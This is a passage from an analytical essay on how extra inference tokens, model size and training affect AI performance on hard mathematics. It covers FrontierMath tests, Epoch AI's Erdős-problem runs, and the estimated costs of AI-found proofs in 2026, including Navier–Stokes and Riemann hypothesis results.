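McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each of 12 public FrontierMath problems, with access to Python and a command line.

The limit of ten million tokens per attempt covered input, output and reasoning. Because an attempt could grow far longer than the text these models can process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, a technique called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, it was told whether the answer was right in half the attempts and received only an acknowledgement in the other half. An attempt ended early if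 the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

The six models gained an average of 11.7 percentage points between one million and ten million tokens, with a spread of plus or minus 11.0. The spread is apparently the standard deviation across the models, so some probably gained almost nothing and others more than 20 points.

The next table shows the rank correlation between the models' release dates and three results on each test. A correlation of 1 means the newer model had the higher value in every pair, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the older model always did. The result in the middle column is the slope of the scaling curve from the budget at which a model first scores 5% to the point where its curve levels off.

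| Test | Score at the largest budget | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens | Gain from ten short attempts over one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 | not tested |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.47 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.47 |

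Newer models had clearly steeper curves on three of the six tests, including FrontierMath. Six models give only 15 pairs to compare, and a correlation of 0.60 means the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of them. If release date made no difference, agreement at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time. The hacking result is better supported because it covers ten models and 71 tasks.

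To find out where the improvement came from, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how many problems a model could solve on at least two attempts, how often it solved those problems, and how many output tokens each success took. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a model could solve a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points, and its success rate on the problems it could solve rose by about 60 points. Both improvements were larger on harder problems. The estimated number of tokens per success fell by about a third, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

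So the newer models probably need fewer tokens to solve the same number of problems, and also keep improving at large budgets because they still have solvable problems left. An older model levels off once it has solved the problems within its reach.

The main weakness is the small sample of 12 problems, each worth more than eight percentage points of the score. Only four of them could be solved by all six models, too few to compare token use on a common set. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. That could explain part of their higher scores, but it is less likely to explain gains that appear only after a million tokens, since a model that had memorized an answer would probably give it early. Testing the latest models on FrontierMath would not settle the matter, because GPT-6 Astra has almost no room left to improve on it.

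*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), provides more evidence from hacking tasks. It measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the horizon at the current frontier from about two hours to 14. The stronger model gained far more hours, but the ratios were similar, about sixfold and sevenfold, so whether it gained more depends partly on which measure is used. Across all the models of the past year, though, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger limit, even when growth is measured in doublings.

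Although averages like these don't show it, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Second answers and fresh starts

Letting models resubmit answers raised their FrontierMath scores by an average of 6.4 points over their first answers. The gain was 7.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 5.3 when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 90% of the gain came within three submissions. Newer models did not gain consistently more or less from resubmitting than older ones.

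When models received feedback, 65% of attempts ended with a right answer, 30% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 5% reached the limit of ten million tokens. In most of the failures, the model was stuck on an answer the checker had already rejected. A higher limit would not have helped these attempts unless something also made the model change its approach.

Starting again is one way to do that, but it helped little on FrontierMath. With ten million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 62.5% of problems on average, while ten attempts of one million tokens each had a coverage of 65.3%. Below about nine million tokens in total, the single attempt did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools and many answers took few tokens, ten attempts did better from about 219,000 tokens.

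For the three newest models, one long FrontierMath attempt beat ten short ones even at the full ten million tokens. Across all six models, ten attempts still scored 2.8 points higher on average, so the three older models must have gained more than 5.6 points on average from splitting their tokens. This fits the difference in their curves, because an older model that has levelled off loses little from shorter attempts, while a newer one misses solutions it would have found later in a long attempt.

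McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or last answer instead of accepting any correct answer. Scores fell on most tests, but the comparison between long and short attempts gave the same result.

### Larger models on simple tasks

Models from different generations differ in size, data and training method, so comparing their results can't show which of these matters. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) concentrated on size, testing five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. All five were distilled from R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's output. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position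 in a list. Each model attempted 100 problems of each size, up to 500 items, and could write up to 75,000 tokens per answer.

For each model, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items n:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞)·e^(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is the chance on a hypothetical problem of size zero, p_∞ is the floor the curve approaches, and ν is the number of items over which the gap above the floor shrinks to 37% of its starting value. On addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long. The exponent was also between zero and one on the other three tasks.

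Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If the floor is zero, the fitted values imply that the smallest model gets about 3.7% of numbers wrong and the largest about 0.3%.

At a given problem size, however, the length of correct answers did not change systematically with the number of parameters, although correct answers were longer for larger problems. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much compute per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so each attempt also takes about 47 times as much compute.

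These tasks test only part of what hard mathematics requires. The method for adding numbers is obvious, so a larger model can't save tokens by choosing a better approach and must still process every number. The models also learned from the same teacher, which probably made their answers similar in length. The finding about token use is therefore weak evidence about proofs. The finding about reliability seems more likely to apply to them, because a long proof also contains many steps that have to be right. GPT-5.4's success rate on Project Euler likewise fell roughly exponentially with the time people needed to solve the problems.

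Laber and colleagues varied the size of the problem rather than the token budget, so they did not directly measure which models gain more from extra tokens. Studies that varied the compute disagree. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and found clearer and more stable gains for larger models. The gains also depended on training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose by 30.0% with one training method and by 13.8% with another.

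*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the opposite on questions about images, where small models of two to eight billion parameters gained the most. Models benefited only if they were capable enough to follow instructions. This study and the multilingual study could both be right if the larger models had less room to improve on the image tests and the smaller models in the multilingual study were too weak to use extra tokens.

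The results for the five cheap models in Yang and colleagues' study slightly support the claim that stronger models gain more from extra tokens. With four times the budget, the best model solved six more competition problems, three others solved two or three more, and one solved one fewer. Each model had only one run at each budget, so luck could explain much of the difference.

### Do stronger models need fewer tokens?

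McFadyen and colleagues found no clear saving in tokens on FrontierMath, and Laber and colleagues found almost none on simple tasks. Other comparisons show large savings. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold.

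Prices in Yang and colleagues' study imply a similar difference between models available at the same time. GLM-5, an open-weight model, cost $0.175 per competition problem at $3.20 per million output tokens, so it wrote at most about 55,000 tokens per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cost less per problem, $0.103, despite its higher price of $20 per million output tokens, so it wrote at most about 5,000 tokens per problem. Opus solved 95% of the problems and GLM-5 solved 65%.

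The most likely explanation is that these studies count different tokens. McFadyen's and Laber's teams measured the length of successful attempts only, whereas the other totals include failures, which are often long. Raising a model's success rate from 20% to 80% cuts the average number of attempts per solution from 5 to 1.25, so each solution takes a quarter of the tokens even if attempts stay the same length. Epoch AI's comparison also used different effort settings, with o4-mini at high and GPT-5.2 at low.

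### A stronger model or more attempts?

If a checker can recognise a right answer, the average cost of a solution is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A stronger model is therefore cheaper per solution when its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. For example, a model that costs ten times as much per attempt has to succeed more than ten times as often.

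The addition results show how this comparison changes with difficulty. The table uses the fitted values of ν for the smallest and largest models. For simplicity, it sets p_0 to 100% and the floor to zero, and gives every attempt the same number of tokens.

| Numbers to add | Chance of success, 1.5 billion parameters | Chance of success, 70 billion | Small model's compute per solution, relative to the large one's |
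|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 0.1 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 0.7 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 24 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | 800 times |

For lists of up to about 110 numbers, repeated attempts by the small model take less compute than using the large model. Beyond that, the small model's success rate falls so quickly that the large model soon needs far less compute in total, even though each attempt takes 47 times as much. Something similar probably happens in mathematics, which would fit Snell and colleagues' finding that a larger model mostly did better on hard questions, but no study has measured where the crossover lies for proofs. Without a reliable checker, the crossover should come earlier, because the small model's rare right answers are hard to pick out.

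A more expensive model isn't necessarily stronger on every task. On the 100 programming problems in Yang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 in one attempt each at $0.013 per problem, while Opus 5.5 solved 93 at $0.028.

### Training compute against inference compute

Before a model exists, developers face a similar choice between spending compute on training it and spending compute on each answer it later gives. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), cites two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that multiplying inference compute by about 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 100. If the relationship holds at other scales, multiplying inference compute by about 32 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10.

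A separate estimate fits this fairly well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that an ordinary model would need about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on MATH, a mock AIME and a science test. Ord found that one such reasoning model's reasoning was about 30 times as long as an ordinary model's. The agreement may be partly luck, since reasoning models also benefit from their additional training.

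The better choice depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose a developer has spent T on training and expects to spend I on answering questions. Multiplying training compute by 100 costs another 99T. If this includes making the model ten times larger, answering the questions costs another 9I. Reasoning 1,000 times as long would cost another 999I instead. More training is cheaper if

99T + 9I < 999I

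which holds when I is more than a tenth of T. Ord notes that leading AI companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so by this estimate they would do better to train a stronger model than to make every answer 1,000 times longer. For someone with a single open problem to solve, extra tokens cost far less than a new model, as long as the existing one can make use of them.

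Training and inference compute also reinforce each other. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that he assumed it was built on. On the hardest MATH problems, training raised the score by 6 points when both models used the same number of tokens, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. On a mock AIME, training added 4 points and longer reasoning added 45. Ord therefore attributes 82% of the MATH improvement and 92% of the AIME improvement to extra tokens.

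Dividing the gain between training and extra tokens is somewhat arbitrary, because the model learned to use such long chains productively through training. Most of the gain required both. The figures could equally support the claim that better training makes extra tokens more valuable. A straight scaling curve alone would not establish that claim, because brute-force sampling can produce a similar line, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out.

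### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord also compared inference compute with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. If a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and by r points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, then multiplying inference by x has the same effect as multiplying reinforcement learning by

x^(b/r)

OpenAI's charts for o1 show AIME accuracy rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord takes the gain from inference to be twice the gain from reinforcement learning for the same multiple of compute, so 100 times the inference matches 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. Using the rounded percentages above, the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning is nearer 4,000 times. A later chart is consistent with Ord's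 estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute across o1 and o3.

Reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it took so little compute. Raising its compute from 1% to 10% of that used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, increases total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

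Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. It comes from a few points on charts that OpenAI first published without numbers on the compute axis, although Ord also cites a version with relative values. Better training methods could change the figure substantially. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling r would reduce Ord's 10,000 to 100.

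Epoch AI also expects the high cost to be temporary, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. OpenAI's cost per solved problem fell between First Proof's second and third rounds, which is consistent with this trend so far, though the problems were different. The decline could slow if very small models can't acquire general abilities, and it may look faster than it is because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

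The two sides largely agree on the central point. Epoch AI accepts that adding tokens is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens. It also accepts that reinforcement learning makes new tasks solvable largely by letting models use longer outputs well.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term only when a model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost. If one model's proof costs $50 and would take $5,000 of a mathematician's time, and its successor's proof costs $500 and would take $50,000, both cost 1% as much as the human work. The successor uses ten times as many tokens, but only because its task is larger.

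Inference compute can also improve training. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), the writer Gwern argued that search raises scores quickly but the gains soon level off, so further progress needs a smarter model to guide the search. Each problem solved through long search can become training data for that model. The model may then solve similar problems with little search, so the extra tokens are used once for training rather than for every answer.

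### Training a model for repeated sampling

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model they know will make many attempts at each problem. A common guideline, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio is chosen to give the best predictions for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute later used to run the model.

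With fixed compute budgets for training and for use, a model half the size can train on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for this tradeoff to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model than Chinchilla scaling recommends, trained on far more text per parameter.

They then tested the prediction. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage. Its budgets allowed about 115 billion training tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and 27 attempts per question. A model with 455 million parameters, trained on 21 tokens per parameter, close to the usual guideline, was limited to two attempts and reached 27.3%. The smaller, longer-trained model won on all eight tasks, and the advantage remained after further training on the three tasks where they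 checked.

The result applies most clearly to easy questions with a perfect checker, and a user who had to choose among 27 answers without one would gain less. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none of the tasks was hard mathematics. As the addition example shows, a small model's success rate can fall so fast with difficulty that no practical number of attempts makes up for it.

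Gwern had objected to earlier arguments for training small models longer, because a developer can instead train a large model and distil it into a small one. Training from scratch may therefore not be the best way to get a small model. Roberts and colleagues did not test distillation.

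## What do the open problems solved in 2026 show about returns?

In 2026, AI systems solved some open problems for a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens each, and at least one for millions of dollars. These costs are weak evidence about returns, because companies mostly published them for successes and left out failures. The best evidence comes from a test on a fixed list of 68 problems, where spending about eleven times as much raised the number solved from two to five.

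### Ten results for about $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on August 1, presents results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups.

OpenAI priced the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten problems, or $200 each, and Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives it as the total. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after OpenAI's page, read it as just under $2,000 per problem.

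GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, according to Epoch AI, so the same tokens would cost about $4,000 at Astra's prices. At $50 per million output tokens, $4,000 buys at most 80 million tokens, or eight million per problem. The figure covers only the search for solutions, not the later work in which OpenAI's staff used the model to prepare manuscripts and the model translated each argument into Lean.

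An Anthropic result from the same month cost a similar amount. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to settle the hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model explored 650 unsuccessful ideas before coordinating about 60 subagents, and wrote 31 million output tokens in total. At the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, these tokens would cost about $1,240.

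### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started and used roughly 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

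If the group was that large throughout, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens, not much more than the eight million per problem estimated for August. Most of the extra compute therefore went to running more agents rather than to longer work by each one. But the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so their work did not consist of the independent attempts that coverage measures.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

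A few days earlier, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had answered the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in a version where no outside force acts on the fluid. They took about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would amount to 880,000, or 176 times as many. This ratio does not measure how much harder Navier–Stokes is, because the agents working on it had the Euler solution to start from, and a smaller group might have succeeded too. The run's 130 billion tokens were enough under those conditions, but one run does not establish whether 13 billion would have been enough, or how often a second run of the same size would succeed.

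### Hundreds of results at three hours each

In October, OpenAI released results on hundreds of further problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

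*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. The release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

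Leech and colleagues estimated that three Pro-hours equal 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The range is wide because OpenAI reported the compute in hours of a commercial service, not in tokens.

The three-hour average also fits some results poorly. One of the most important, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so the total compute behind it includes the compute used for those results.

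On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib have verified the proof. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages but gives no figure for compute.

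At an assumed 500 words per page, writing 250,000 pages once would take about 170 million tokens, or $6,700 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. That is a rough minimum. The search presumably cost much more, since a model writes many drafts and failed attempts for each page it keeps.

### Binder's estimates

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the number of floating-point operations used to produce each of these results, with the aim of comparing them on a common scale. The table converts its lowest and highest estimates into dollars at about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, the rate implied by its averages.

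| Task | Problems with data | Mean cost | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | $110 | about $7 | about $330 |
| Formalising a solution in Lean | 49 | $940 | about $10 | about $8,200 |
| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution | 1 | $2.7 million | – | – |

Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain. AI companies do not publish the number of operations, so he inferred it from the related figures they did disclose. The price of computation is also uncertain. His figure for Navier–Stokes works out to about $21 per million output tokens, which is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's public price but could be closer than that price to OpenAI's real cost.

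Binder's mean of $110 also depends on excluding Navier–Stokes as an outlier. Including it with the other nine problems would raise the mean to about $270,000. Neither mean is a good forecast of what the next problem will cost. Still, Binder's $110, the August figure of $200 to $400 per result, and Leech and colleagues' range of $100 to $1,000 suggest that a typical successful search cost hundreds of dollars.

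Formalising appears to cost more than eight times as much as solving, but the two averages cover different sets of problems. The ratio also varies widely between problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Epoch AI reports that the written proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep result that was missing from Mathlib. For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, the Lean proof took much less time than the search.

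Binder estimates that an average paper takes 0.37 years of full-time research, and he uses this as a rough lower bound on the human effort needed for one of these problems. Even a few thousand dollars in tokens would cost far less than a mathematician's salary for more than four months. But this comparison counts only successful work, both by mathematicians and by models.

### Adding the failures

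Terence Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, "Successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted by Epoch AI). A list of solved problems therefore can't show how often an attempt succeeds or what a solution costs on average.

Suppose a share q of attempted problems is solved, a successful attempt costs s on average, and a failed one costs f. The full cost per solved problem is then

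s + f × (1 − q)/q

In the October release, q was 372/4,000, or 9.3%, so there were about 9.75 failures for each success. If a failed attempt used three Pro-hours, like a successful one, each result cost

3 + 3 × 9.75 ≈ 32 Pro-hours

If we count only the 63% of results that fully solve their problem, the compute required rises to about 51 Pro-hours. In dollars, Leech and colleagues' range of $100 to $1,000 per result becomes roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

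The true figure could be higher, because a successful attempt can stop as soon as it finds a proof, while a failed one may continue until it runs out of budget. If failures ran for ten hours on average, each result would have taken about 100 Pro-hours. The figure could also be lower, because a model may stop early on a problem when it finds no promising approach.

If every attempt took three Pro-hours, the whole October effort used about 12,000 Pro-hours, which would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Binder's estimate for Navier–Stokes falls within that range, so OpenAI may have spent about as much on one famous problem as on 4,000 others. Spreading the compute wasn't necessarily the better choice, because three Pro-hours might never be enough for a problem like Navier–Stokes.

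FrontierMath Erdős, for which every attempt is public, shows how much counting failed attempts can raise the cost per solved problem. In the benchmark run, which had a limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, and the other 66 attempts all reached the limit. The run therefore cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, which is 43 times the average cost of the two successes.

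The table applies the same correction to two OpenAI releases, assuming failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

| Effort | Problems attempted | Solved | Cost of a successful attempt | Cost per solved problem, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | $200 | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 | $100–$1,000 | $1,100–$11,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | $233 | $10,000 |

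The first row deserves little weight. OpenAI called the ten August results a "selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. The figure of 500 is a rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on from unnamed "inside sources". The close match with the Erdős test is probably a coincidence.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is unusual because the company disclosed how many tokens it used on everything it attempted at the time. The effort covered all six Millennium problems then open and a few others, and used about 300 billion output tokens. Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Counting every attempt raises the total for one solved Millennium problem from 130 billion tokens to 300 billion, though those tokens also produced the Euler result. The correction is small here because OpenAI moved agents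 to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, so the other problems never received a comparable number of tokens.

When failures go unreported, readers also can't tell how returns change with the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company announces 10 solutions found with a limit of $100 per problem, and later 20 with a limit of $1,000, without saying how many problems it tried. Its success rate doubled from 10% to 20% if it tried the same 100 problems each time, but fell from 10% to 5% if it tried 100 problems the first time and 400 similar ones the second time.

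### More spending on the same Erdős problems

Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems with more than the standard budget, at first by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated costs using those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The failed attempts meant to stop at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra solved one more problem within this larger budget, for $405, but Epoch AI does not count that solution towards the official score.

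Epoch AI then made further attempts, many with larger limits or a different set-up, and Astra solved two more problems. The first two rows of the table describe the same run, the first row with the intended limit and the second with the real one. The total in the second row is calculated from the reported cost of the attempts.

| Spending on all 68 problems | Problems solved | Cost of each additional solved problem |
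|---|---|---|
| About $20,000 (limit of $300 per problem) | 2 | $10,000 |
| About $37,000 (limit of about $550) | 3 | about $17,000 |
| Over $220,000 (repeated attempts, various limits) | 5 | over $90,000 |

This is the closest thing to a scaling curve for important open problems, and it shows steeply diminishing returns. The curve is rough because Epoch AI chose the extra attempts unsystematically and the number of solved problems is tiny. Astra solved each of the last two problems in only one of three attempts, so with slightly different luck the total could have been three.

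Nearly all the extra money went to problems that Astra never solved. Epoch AI made 172 complete attempts at 56 such problems, and every attempt failed. If these problems all had the same success rate, it would probably be below 2%, since at 2% there would be only a 3% chance of 172 failures in a row. Their success rates surely differ, though, and a few may be well above 2%.

Returns were quite different on individual problems within Astra's reach. It disproved problem 74, a conjecture about infinite graphs, in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. With a limit of $100, two of the six would have succeeded, with $200 four, and with $300 all six. On problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, a limit of $150 would have stopped all four attempts and a limit of $250 would have stopped none. So for these two problems a modest increase in the budget turned likely failure into reliable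 success, while for most of the 68 even several full attempts achieved nothing, and an average over the whole list doesn't show either pattern.

Costs also vary widely for the same problem, so the price of any single announced result is only a rough guide to what a solution costs. The most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest, with the same model. Some of this variation may come from differences in the arguments found, since Epoch AI's first impression is that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. But on problem 1, two disproofs that cost $405 and $1,384 appear to be essentially the same.

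Astra's 3% probably understates its mathematical ability, because the $300 has to cover writing a proof in Lean as well as finding the argument. Binder's mean cost for formalising alone is $940. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of these problems and still fail the test.

The four other models that Epoch AI tested at launch, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, each scored 0%. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about 6% of the time, so a score of 0% doesn't prove that a model had no chance of solving any. The results show that successes were uncommon in September at this budget, but two solved problems against none is too small a difference to rank the models or compare how they use tokens.

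### Which problems, and with whose help?

Success rates depend on the list of problems as much as on the budget. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the 68 problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones still open. OpenAI's list of 4,000 probably included many easier ones, so its 9.3% success rate can't be compared with Astra's 3%.

A company could also improve its success rate by attempting mostly obscure problems that few people had tried. Binder's data are evidence against this as a general explanation of the 2026 results. He ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers, and counted how many have been resolved since May.

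| Rank by number of mentions | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% |

Before 2026, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the problems in each group per year. Some of the new proofs may turn out to be flawed, but the recent rate is so much higher that a few errors would make little difference. AI has also done more than find counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found. Explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results in Binder's top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people resolved over the past decade.

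But fame is a poor measure of how many tokens a problem needs. Binder suggests that AI solved half of the top ten either by luck or because companies put extra effort into the most famous problems. The table leaves out failures and the compute spent on each problem, so we can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

The choice of problem can even change after the work is done. Anthropic's August attempt to have its model resolve the Riemann hypothesis failed at that goal, but it counts as a success because the model found a different result worth publishing. This is normal and useful in research, but anyone calculating a success rate has to fix the goal in advance.

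Human guidance also affects how much compute a problem takes, since a good hint can keep a model from exploring many bad approaches. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After the Euler result, they moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

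OpenAI also began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which made success seem more likely. The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on related equations for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof did not. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products had helped improve its models.

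If outside ideas did help, the agents would have needed more than 130 billion tokens on their own. For the October release, OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, so readers cannot check how much guidance went into the others. Similarly, no one has measured how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed to their work on the Riemann hypothesis. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this problem because its agents work without human help.

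### A better model or a bigger budget?

In Epoch AI's tests, Astra solved five of the 17 Erdős problems that people and AI systems had solved by October 29, and failed on the other 12. Many of the solutions came from the stronger internal model behind OpenAI's October release.

The rise from five to 17 probably came more from the stronger model than from extra tokens on each attempt. Epoch AI spent more than $3,200 per problem on Astra, averaged over the whole list, while OpenAI's successful attempts in October averaged between $100 and $1,000, if Leech and colleagues are right about the price of a Pro-hour. Some of the gain may also come from searching for proofs in ordinary prose, so that the model doesn't have to write Lean until it has an argument. OpenAI's averages aren't specific to these problems, though, so a few of them may have taken much larger budgets.

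OpenAI was still training the internal model during the Navier–Stokes run, and switched the agents to a newer version when it became available. The later progress may therefore have come partly from the extra training and partly from the extra hours, and the published totals don't separate the two.

The systems in First Proof's October round tried the same problems at different levels of spending, but they also differed in design. A clean test would run an older and a newer model on the same open problems at several budgets, and publish every attempt. Epoch AI has called for a similar study on its Erdős problems, to measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

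## How should a token budget be set and divided?

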